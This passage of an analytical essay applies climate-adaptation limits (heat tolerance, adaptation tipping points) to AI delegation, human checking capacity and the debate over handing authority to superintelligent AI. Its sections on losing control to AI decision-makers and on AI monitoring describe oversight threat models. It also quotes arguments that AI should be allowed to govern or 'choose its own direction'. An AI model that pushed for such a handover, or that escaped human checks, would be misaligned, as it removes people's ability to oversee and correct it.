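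In warm, humid air, this happened at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C, more than four degrees below the theoretical threshold. In hotter, drier air, it happened at even lower wet-bulb temperatures. Vecellio, Huber and Kenney explain the gap in *Why not 35°C?* (2024). (Huber had helped derive the original figure.) The theory assumed that skin stays at 35°C, but the volunteers' skin reached between 36 and 38.5°C, which reduced the temperature difference that moves heat from the core to the skin. The theory also assumed completely wet skin, but people can sweat only so much, and their clothes slow evaporation.

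With this revision, Vecellio and colleagues find that global warming of between 1.5 and 2°C, rather than 7°C, would expose many people in South and East Asia, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa to heat their bodies cannot offset.

However, the two numbers measure different things. Sherwood and Huber asked when a resting body in ideal conditions can no longer lose heat. The experiments measured when a lightly active, clothed person can no longer keep a steady temperature, and the researchers stopped long before anyone was in danger of dying. Someone at a wet-bulb temperature of 31°C is under a strain that builds over hours, and they may recover in a cooler place. The volunteers also lived in the temperate climate of central Pennsylvania, so people in Kolkata or Lagos, who are more used to heat, might do better. Vecellio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on people from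 hotter regions.

The procedure could also have given misleading results, since conditions that change every five minutes may not give a body time to settle. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) tested the new limits in a chamber at the University of Ottawa for *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*. According to the magazine Grist, a dozen people sat at 42°C while the humidity rose, and after several hours their core temperatures began to climb. The University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* presents the result as confirming the lower figures.

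Other research suggests that the limit varies with age and conditions. In every comparison in *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults*, older volunteers lost control of their body temperature in milder conditions than young ones. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* modelled survival rather than the ability to keep a steady body temperature, and put the limit between about 25.8 and 34.1°C for young adults and between about 21.9 and 33.7°C for older ones. The lowest figures apply to hot, dry air, where the old threshold underestimates the danger most.

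But some estimates have gone up. *HomoTherm*, a 2026 modelling study, compared four models of how people exchange heat with their surroundings. One model, which holds the skin at 35°C, reproduced the 35°C threshold, assuming people can sweat enough. The other three gave a survival limit above 37°C. In the HomoTherm model, skin and core both warm as a person overheats, and hotter skin can give off heat to hotter surroundings. Vecellio and colleagues also cite skin getting hotter than 35°C, but to explain why people stop being able to keep a steady temperature sooner than the theory predicted. Both findings can be true if a body that loses its normal temperature can then settle, at least for a while, at a higher one that it can survive.

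A 2026 review, *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, concludes that the chamber experiments refine the theoretical limit without contradicting it. It recommends that researchers speak of critical combinations of conditions instead of one universal threshold. Another review, *How hot is too hot for people?*, considers separately whether people can survive the heat, carry on ordinary life in it, and work productively in it. A construction worker will have to stop working long before the heat could kill her. If her objective is to earn a living outdoors, she may reach her limit on a day that an office worker finds merely unpleasant.

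The revisions have not changed the basic claim, which nobody in this dispute denies, that some combinations of heat and humidity are more than any unprotected body can survive. Researchers are confident of this because they know the mechanism, and no amount of training or money changes the direction in which heat flows. They agree much less on where the limit lies, because that depends on who the person is, what the person is doing and what counts as failure. Researchers can therefore be certain that a hard limit exists even when their estimates of it differ by ten degrees or more.

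### Adaptation tipping points

For most objectives, researchers have no physical law to start from. Planners usually start with a climate scenario and work out what it will do to a country. In 2010, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues, who worked on water management in the Netherlands, proposed starting instead with an existing policy and working out how much change it could cope with before it stopped meeting its stated objective. They called this point an adaptation tipping point.

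Suppose that a coastal town has a flood wall which the sea now overtops once in 1,000 years on average, and that the town's stated objective is to flood no more than once in 100 years. The sea can then rise until floods have become ten times as frequent. From tide records, engineers can estimate how much higher the water stands in a once-in-1,000-years storm than in a once-in-100-years storm. If the difference is 70 cm, a rise in sea level of 70 cm makes overtopping ten times as frequent, provided that the storms themselves do not change. More generally, if the sea has risen by *s* centimetres, the expected number of floods per year is

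*f* = 0.001 × 10^(*s*/70)

and the policy reaches its tipping point when *f* equals 0.01, at *s* = 70.

When this happens depends on how fast the sea rises. At 5 mm a year the town has 140 years, and at 10 mm a year it has 70. The town can prepare without knowing which forecast is right. It can measure the sea level every year and start planning a new defence early enough to finish building it before the rise reaches 70 cm.

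An adaptation tipping point is where one policy fails, though the town may have others. Raising the wall by 35 cm would move the tipping point from 70 cm to 105 cm. After that the town might build a storm barrier or move its lowest streets uphill. Planners call such a sequence an adaptation pathway. The town reaches a limit to adaptation only when it reaches a tipping point and has no further measure it can take. O'Neill and colleagues write that settlements on coastal flood plains may reach soft limits, for social, institutional and financial reasons, well before technical solutions run out. If the town cannot borrow the money for a higher wall, its soft limit is at 70 cm, even if the foundations could carry another two metres.

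The method's main advantage is that it requires people to state the objective and choose a quantity to measure, which they can also do for threats other than flooding. Its weakness is that it takes the objective as given. If the council decided that one flood in 50 years was acceptable, the same formula would put the tipping point at 91 cm instead of 70. On paper the town would have gained decades, although the wall would be no higher and residents would be flooded twice as often. The calculation also ignores effects outside the policy's objective, so a wall that kept out the sea but ruined the fishing harbour would pass the test. The method works best where people already agree on a standard, as they often do for floods, and less well where they still disagree about what to protect.

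### Indicators for a whole society

Juhola and colleagues want to extend adaptation pathways to whole societies, using their scale of objectives. For example, they suggest measuring democracy with existing indices of civil rights, political participation and free elections. Researchers would then combine these indicators with climate projections, population and income scenarios, and models of damage to find the conditions under which a society could no longer secure one of its objectives.

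In their scheme, a society has fewer options as it approaches its limits, because tightening constraints rule out one measure after another. Counting the measures still available would therefore be a natural way to get early warning of a limit, though Juhola and colleagues do not propose this count as a single indicator. It would be especially useful for soft limits, where the people concerned may run out of options while losses are still modest.

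Juhola and colleagues also want models to cover several hazards at once. Most current models cover only one, but they take the COVID-19 pandemic and recent extreme weather as signs that people are most likely to reach limits when several shocks arrive together or in quick succession. A town that needs three years to recover from a flood is in trouble if another flood, or a drought, comes in the second year. Because nobody can assign reliable probabilities to such sequences, the researchers suggest running the models over a wide range of plausible futures and looking for the combinations in which adaptation fails. This kind of modelling has already been used to plan for the future of winter tourism.

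Juhola and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to define several of the ethical concepts, have to use substitutes for things they cannot measure directly, and often lack data. Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each indicator. Suppose a country scores 0.9 out of 1 for basic needs and 0.3 for democratic government, and researchers treat any overall score below 0.5 as a sign that a limit is close. The country scores 0.6 if the two indicators have equal weight, but 0.45 if democratic government counts three times as much as basic needs, so the choice of weights determines whether researchers conclude that a limit is close.

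Averaging across objectives can also hide a failure, because a high score for food supply would offset a low score for fair elections. Juhola and colleagues say a system is liable to change into a different state once it can no longer secure one of its objectives, even if it still secures the others. This suggests that each objective should have its own threshold. But the paper also says that researchers do not agree on the thresholds or on how the dimensions affect one another.

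Some climate researchers recommend choosing methods according to what is already known about a place. Where evidence is good, modellers can build on it and test their results. Where evidence is scarce and constraints are severe, these researchers recommend quick, qualitative studies with local people to find out what matters before anyone builds a model. This is sensible because a lack of evidence is most dangerous where people have the least room to adapt.

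The framework is still a proposal. Juhola and colleagues used no data, and they say it would need robust validation. That will be difficult because, to check whether the indicators give a warning in time, researchers would need well-documented cases of societies that reached a limit, with a record of what people wanted and which options they had left. Only nine of the papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed come close to that level of detail.

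## Applying the definition of a limit to AI delegation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) applies the climate distinction between mitigation and adaptation to AI. It defines adaptation as changing parts of society to reduce the expected harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread.

Bernardi and colleagues expect mitigation, which they call capability modification, to become less effective on its own as AI gets cheaper to develop. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments would eventually have to supervise very small firms, and perhaps individuals. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, removing virology from a model's capabilities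 would prevent it from helping medical students with the subject as well as bioterrorists.

### From an AI capability to its effects

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from AI to damage into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. Those three steps would occur if a criminal used AI to write emails that tricked an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to its files, then sold the files to a foreign government.

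- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could hide its staff's contact details.
- Defence accepts that the emails will arrive and tries to stop them working, for instance by training staff to recognize them.
- Remedy accepts that the criminal gets in and limits the damage. The manufacturer could keep some false documents on its servers.

In the paper's example of losing control to AI decision-makers, nobody needs to intend harm. Institutions rely more on AI because it seems to decide faster or better than people, and it gradually takes over from board members, policymakers and military commanders. This can lead to still more reliance, because people bring in AI auditors when the AI's work becomes too complicated for them to supervise unaided. The initial harm occurs when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and nobody can oversee them. The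 wider damage could be a series of bad decisions, a population that has forgotten how to run things, or, if the AI's goals conflict with people's, a catastrophe for humanity.

For avoidance, Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. Defences include human approval of important decisions, audits and protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role. They offer these measures to stimulate ideas and do not claim they would work.

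"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" calls a society resilient if it can keep repeating a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. The paper acknowledges that adaptation can fail, that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that some damage may be irreversible. But it does not discuss when the cycle stops working. It refers to "unacceptable" harm without saying who decides what is acceptable, and it has no term for an actor who has run out of measures.

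Other work on resilience to AI often starts from a shock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts measures by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover from it or make society less vulnerable to the next one. This scheme fits a cyberattack well but delegation less well, because an institution could hand over one decision after another without suffering a shock.

### An invented benefits office

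The IPCC's definition of a limit could fill the gap that Bernardi and colleagues leave. Neither they nor the IPCC apply the definition to AI delegation, so that application is an inference from both sources, and the case used to test it is invented.

A public benefits office employs forty caseworkers, who decide 20,000 claims a year. Claimants appeal 1,000 of these decisions. Ten senior officials hear the appeals, and each has 1,200 hours a year to do so. Understanding and deciding a case takes about ten hours, so they can handle about 1,200 appeals a year. The office wants the official who decides each appeal to understand the case well enough to explain, without AI help, why the claimant won or lost and which fact would have changed the result.

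The office then lets an AI system make the first decision on each claim and recommend an outcome for each appeal. Waiting times fall sharply, people who had been put off by the delays apply, and the office now decides 40,000 claims a year. If claimants appeal as often as before, there are 2,000 appeals. The officials only have time to understand 1,200 of them, so they glance at the other 800 and approve whatever the AI recommends.

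| Part of the definition | Boigu Island | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Coastal erosion and a rising sea | AI makes first decisions and recommends outcomes on appeal |
| Actor | The residents | The office |
| Objective | To keep their way of life on the island | An official who understands the case decides every appeal |
| Intolerable risk | Flooding that makes staying unreasonably risky | Officials decide more than 2% of appeals without understanding them |
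| Adaptive actions | Raising houses, improving the seawall and drains | Hiring officials, simplifying the rules, preparing better files, delegating less |
| Constraints | Little high ground, too little money and too few staff | A fixed budget, a legal deadline for appeals, few qualified applicants |

Officials do not understand 40% of the appeals they decide, far more than the 2% the office had agreed to tolerate. The office has not necessarily reached a limit, though, because seven more officials would solve the problem. If it cannot afford them, and every other measure is also unavailable or insufficient, the office is at a soft limit. To establish this, an assessor would have to check each measure, as researchers do with farmers.

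Whether a limit has been reached also depends on the actor. A claimant whose disability needs explanation has the same objective as the office but far fewer options. If her appeal is among the 800, she can complain, find a lawyer or give up. She may reach her limit while the office is still trying to hire staff.

### Choosing how much to delegate

Unlike the residents of Boigu, who cannot lower the sea, the office can switch off its AI. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes a way to measure how well societies could withstand the effects of advanced AI, cites a definition of resilience as the ability to cope with "external stresses and disturbances". Delegation is hardly an external stress for the office, because the office signed the contract for it.

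Under Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, declining to use a capability counts as an adaptation, specifically avoidance, because it changes neither the capability nor its spread. An actor who can still delegate less has therefore not reached a limit, however badly things are going.

The assessor therefore has to find out whether the office can actually delegate less. During the first year, the office still employs its forty caseworkers. It could return to deciding 20,000 claims a year, and its officials could again understand every appeal, although the queue of undecided claims would grow by 20,000 a year. If the office has cut the caseworkers to eight two years later, they could decide only 4,000 claims a year, even if they were as skilled as before. Delegating less would still be possible in principle, but the office would need money to rehire before it could do so.

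Competition and habit can also remove the option of refusing AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, as saying that organizations end up "giving more of oneself" to AI whatever their original goal. This is an insider's impression rather than a study, though Bernardi and colleagues expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to lead to much the same result. If a company's rivals cut their prices by automating, the company may be unable to refuse AI without going out of business.

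This difference complicates the comparison but does not invalidate it. People also cause climate change, and the world as a whole chooses how much to emit. AI is unusual in how often the actor who has to adapt also chose the change. For actors who did not choose it, such as the claimant, the climate definition applies almost unaltered.

### No equivalent of temperature

AR6 can tie limits to 1.5, 2 or 3°C of warming, but delegation to AI has no such scale. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Campbell put the share of research and development work that Claude led at 26%. Both figures measure delegation at one company, but not how many of its important decisions people still make.

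Counting delegated decisions would not help much in identifying a limit, because a decision about a bus pass would count as much as one about a disability pension. The benefits office might delegate 95% of its first decisions and still meet its objective, if few people appealed. Another office might delegate only the ranking of cases by urgency, but that ranking would determine who gets help before their rent is due.

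Bernardi and colleagues add that AI often causes harm in a more indirect, diffuse and unpredictable way than climate change or smoking does. Measuring delegation well would therefore not be enough to predict how much harm it will cause.

For one office this is only a complication. The Dutch planners' method, which estimates how much change a policy can take before it misses its objective, works with any relevant quantity. The benefits office can count appeals and officials' hours. Its present arrangements fail once appeals exceed 1,200 a year, or slightly more with the 2% tolerance, and it can track appeals as they rise towards that limit.

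This part of the comparison does not hold for a whole society, though. AR6 supports a table of limits listed against levels of warming, but nobody could draw up a similar table for levels of AI delegation, because the same level would mean different things in a hospital, a court and a software company. Claims about limits will have to be local, or at least confined to one kind of decision.

### Using AI to adapt to AI

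AI can help society cope with some of the effects of AI, whereas a hotter climate rarely helps people cope with heat. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage this use of AI. They suggest, for example, letting defenders use the most advanced systems to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers with older systems can exploit them.

The benefits office could use its AI to write a short, well-organized summary of each case file. If this cut the time per appeal from ten hours to six, the same ten officials could decide all 2,000 appeals, and the apparent limit would be gone.

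That depends on whether the officials still understand the cases or only the summaries. The office could find out by giving some officials the full files for a sample of fifty appeals that their colleagues had already decided from summaries. If the colleagues had missed a decisive fact in five of them, the rate would be 10%, or about 200 appeals a year, and the summaries alone would not secure the objective. People have to read the original documents for this test, because a second AI system might overlook the same things as the first.

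At the scale of a society, the computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes to use AI monitoring to keep people in control and to keep well-behaved AI systems ahead of badly behaved ones. Mowshowitz, who summarizes the proposal, notes that it would also need a cap on the rate of AI progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. The proposal relies on this cap, a form of mitigation, to give adaptation enough time.

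People can use AI to adapt to AI, which complicates the comparison with climate, though the comparison still holds. The nearest climate parallel is an air conditioner running on coal-fired electricity, which protects people from the heat while adding to its cause. AI's role as a tool also makes the list of adaptation options unstable. An assessor who concludes in March that an office has nothing left to try may be wrong by June, when a better model comes out. This is a reason to put a date on every claim about a soft limit and to test each new tool against the original objective before adding it to the list.

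### Changing what people will tolerate

Suppose five years have passed. Most of the officials joined after the AI arrived and have never read a full case file. Claimants get an answer in a day and say in surveys that they are content. The council that oversees the office used to let officials decide up to 2% of appeals without understanding them, and it now raises that share to 50%. The limit disappears, even though the office has not added officials or improved its files.

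The council may have learned that the AI's recommendations were reliable and that experience did not bear out the fear behind the old rule. Or everyone may have forgotten what it was like to argue a case before someone who had read it. The record of the council's vote would be the same in either case.

Values also change in climate adaptation, and O'Neill and colleagues concede that this makes limits harder to assess. But AI systems, unlike a rising sea, communicate with the people they affect. They advise officials, answer claimants' questions and draft the papers on which councils vote. Bernardi and colleagues cite research from 2024 and earlier in which language models were already about as persuasive as people. In their example of election manipulation, one possible harm is that voters weigh the candidates differently than their "authentic selves" would. AI could distort people's judgement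 of which risks are tolerable in the same way, even if no one intended it.

The definition needs a standard of intolerable risk that is independent of what is being assessed, but AI could change the standard as well as the risk. This problem comes closest to breaking the comparison. An office can partly protect itself by writing down its objective and its tolerance for risk before delegating, and by asking outsiders who do not use the system to review any change to them. A society that uses AI for nearly everything has few such outsiders. The comparison would fail there, because an assessor could no longer tell whether the society had adapted to the risk or had just stopped objecting to it.

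### The dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI

All this assumes that people agree on the objective from the start. A public argument among AI companies in November 2026 showed that they do not, at least on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that they are safer.

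The writer Scott Alexander goes further, saying that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it shared their values, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo (2026) quotes and disagrees with this passage in *Handing over humanity*, and doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent.

There is a serious argument for handing over authority, even in the benefits office. Even officials who understand the case might get 8% of appeals wrong, while the AI gets 3% wrong. With 2,000 appeals a year, keeping the decisions with officials would then give 100 more people the wrong answer each year, and some of them would be unable to pay their rent. If the objective is for people to receive what the law entitles them to, handing the appeals to the AI is a successful adaptation.

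The other side cares about who decides as well as the result. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, gives human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. By this standard, handing over the appeals is a failure however accurately AI decides them.

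Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes that many people in the industry accept a handover to AI because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, gave this view its name. At the lecture, Ball argued that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more unemployment by now than has occurred (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). That is fair evidence against their timing but weaker evidence about where the process ends. Ball conceded as much, saying that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

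Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the view that Axios had associated with him, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

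Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. In February, as Mills reported, he said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions. Mowshowitz considers the Axios framing uncharitable and the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The remarks are compatible if handing over a life-critical task differs from handing over government.

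That distinction can be hard to maintain, as the benefits office shows. Deciding an appeal is a bounded task that the AI may do well, but it also means using state power over someone who may have no other income. Amodei's principle does not settle whether the office may delegate the decision. Neither does Altman's, since a council that votes to automate its appeals is arguably exercising control over its own future.

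An assessor cannot resolve this disagreement by measuring more carefully. Letting actors state their own objectives does not resolve it either, because different actors in a society, such as the office's claimants, officials and taxpayers, may want different things. The assessor can still report a separate result for each objective. With 2,000 appeals, ten officials and no money to hire more, the office may have reached a soft limit for the objective of having cases decided by people who understand them, but be far from a limit for the objective of paying people correctly.

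Mowshowitz doubts that either camp has a workable plan for superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. In the IPCC's terms, he is saying that no known adaptation would keep people in control once such systems exist, which leaves only mitigation.

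## Whether human checking can keep up with AI output

People who have the final say over an AI system's work need to be able to tell when it is wrong, and that takes time. Checking capacity is how much output people can examine well enough to catch errors. If output grows faster than this capacity, people will eventually be unable to check as much as their objective requires.

Checking capacity may be a soft limit in the IPCC's sense. An organisation with too few reviewers could in principle hire more, buy them better tools or produce less, but it may be unable to do any of these now. This is an inference, since none of the studies below uses the IPCC's terms. Deciding whether any of their cases is a limit would require more evidence on objectives and remaining options.

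### A simple model

Suppose that AI output doubles every *d* months while people's capacity to check it stays flat. They can check a share *s0* of it today, and their objective requires them to check at least a share *s_min*. They fall to that minimum after

*T* = *d* × log2(*s0* / *s_min*)

months, where the logarithm counts how many times the share can halve on the way down. Take a team that can check everything today (*s0* = 1) and must check at least a quarter (*s_min* = 0.25), and whose output doubles every year (*d* = 12). It can check half after one year and a quarter after two, so *T* is 24 months.

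If the reviewers learn to work twice as fast, the team gains 12 months, the time output takes to double. Even a tenfold gain in speed adds only 40 months. Continued growth in capacity matters more. If capacity doubles every *c* months, and *c* is longer than *d*, the share reaches the minimum after log2(*s0* / *s_min*) / (1/*d* − 1/*c*) months. If capacity grows at least as fast as output, the share never falls and no limit arises.

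| Checking capacity, with output doubling every 12 months | Months until people can check only 25% |
|---|---|
| Flat | 24 |
| Flat, after reviewers double their speed | 36 |
| Flat, after reviewers work ten times as fast | 64 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 48 |
| Doubles every 12 months | Never |

How soon a team falls short also depends on the share of cases it must understand. The hypothetical benefits office wanted its officials to understand 98% of the appeals they decide. A team that began with just enough capacity to check every appeal would fall below that standard within eleven days.

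An organisation could work out what share of items to check from the errors it is willing to accept. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 4% of items, a check catches 80% of those errors, and the organisation tolerates serious errors in 3.2% of the items it releases. Checking a quarter of the items would catch a fifth of the errors and meet that standard. If a better system made serious errors in only 3.2% of items, the organisation could meet the standard without routine checks. Improvements in AI can therefore postpone or remove the limit, as long as people know the error rate.

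Estimating an AI system's error rate takes much less work than catching every error. A random sample of 1,000 items is enough to estimate a 4% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, whether the system produces a hundred thousand items a year or a hundred million. But checking a sample doesn't help the people whose cases are outside it, and would almost certainly miss a disastrous error that occurs once in 100,000 items.

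### Code review at one company

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not ration its AI tools.

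The developers roughly met the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to developers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when and how much to use AI, but output did rise, and the reviewers had to handle all of the increase.

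| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These figures fit the model fairly well. If the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and 21% of them drew a written comment, the number with a comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Each person therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before, and people handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment, which may involve little scrutiny. The median change also grew from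 35 lines to 61.

He and colleagues looked for signs that more bad code got through and found none. The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

This could mean that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers replaced it adequately. In either case, people would need to check a smaller share of the changes. But a team reverses a change only if somebody notices that it is bad, and a flaw that makes the code harder to maintain may take years to matter. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage. That seems right, although the finding is still evidence against the prediction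 that a doubled reviewing load would cause visible trouble within months.

The company was unusually favourable to AI, with many new code repositories and generous budgets, so its output probably grew faster than most. Open-source software, whose code is public, gives a broader but cruder picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in AI-related repositories of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, about the same as before coding agents existed. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was below 30%, compared with about 50% in early 2024.

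Similarly, He and colleagues found that among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were no less likely than the others to get a human review. Reviewers do not seem to skip code because AI wrote it. More likely, they examine less of all code when a few people submit a lot, although neither study was designed to test this.

Other open-source data are less reassuring. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little previous stake in a project got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. One would expect the opposite if reviewers were focusing on the riskiest changes.

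### From more code to more software

If checking holds back the benefits of AI, people should be writing much more code but finishing only a little more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find this pattern in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, then compared the two groups after adoption. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

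Much of this gain did not reach users. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the results, developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) puts the increase in releases at 20%, although lines of code rose by 741%. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one cannot easily replace the other. In a standard textbook production function that gives the two equal weight, multiplying AI's contribution by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited amount of AI would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the example shows how a fixed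 amount of human work can limit output even when everything else is abundant.

Besides checking, people have to decide what to build, talk to customers and judge when a product is ready. The flat usage figures suggest another explanation, that developers had few new things to offer that people wanted. The study is therefore good evidence of a human bottleneck but weaker evidence that checking causes it.

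A bottleneck also protects users, because code that must wait for a person is not released with errors that nobody has looked for. The company that He and colleagues studied reduced the waiting by sending work around its human reviewers, and late in the study some changes were approved automatically. An organisation whose checking capacity falls behind has to choose between holding work back and releasing it with less checking. Outsiders can easily see a queue, but they may never learn that checking has become less thorough.

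### Preprints and bug reports

Organisations that receive work from the public can also accept less of it. arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before formal review, relies on volunteer moderators to keep out poor ones. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions took almost eight years to double the first time and two years the second time. The September 2026 submissions also produced nearly 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

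Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. She writes that before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers a person could produce. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026).

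The cap was at least the fourth such measure in about a year. Gault reports that arXiv had already stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to find an established one to vouch for them, and announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, had gone further by turning away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that this was partly to ease the pressure on its moderators.

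The cap may do little to reduce total submissions. It doesn't limit the number of people submitting, and anyone who used to submit one paper a month can still submit two. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors in large groups can take turns submitting.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects to the policy itself, arguing that arXiv limits the scientific record to what its volunteers have time for, when its size should depend on how much science people are doing. A researcher with AI tools may now get from a question to a result in days, and rejected papers also count towards the cap. Her complaint is fair, because although arXiv has protected its objective of having people look at every paper, part of the burden falls on careful, productive authors.

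The curl project used to pay people who found security holes in its software, a free program that moves data between computers and runs inside a huge number of other products. AI then made it easy to write a plausible report, but a maintainer still had to work out whether the hole was real. Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated in slides for a talk that worthless AI-written reports made up 30 to 70% of submissions, and noted that the problem had not existed two years earlier.

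LWN, a news site for open-source developers, reports that Stenberg tried several remedies first. People had to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, the project closed its bounty programme. Removing the reward gives people less reason to send in reports they have not checked themselves, though it does not make checking any faster.

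The maintainers did not turn against AI itself. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) collects coverage in which Stenberg counts more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. Stenberg blames the people who send in reports they do not understand. If he is right, making whoever submits AI output bear more of the burden of checking it would be a fairly simple solution to part of the problem. A deposit that the project returned for every honest report might do this, though it would also put off some volunteers who had found real bugs.

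### Testing what AI can do

People also need to check what AI systems can do, because decisions about how far to trust them depend on it. METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026 and find that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

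To measure how long a task takes a person, someone has to do it. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks takes 150 hours if each task lasts one hour, and 4,050 hours, or roughly two person-years, if each lasts 27 hours. If the time horizon kept doubling at the same pace, a year later the same exercise would take about twenty person-years.

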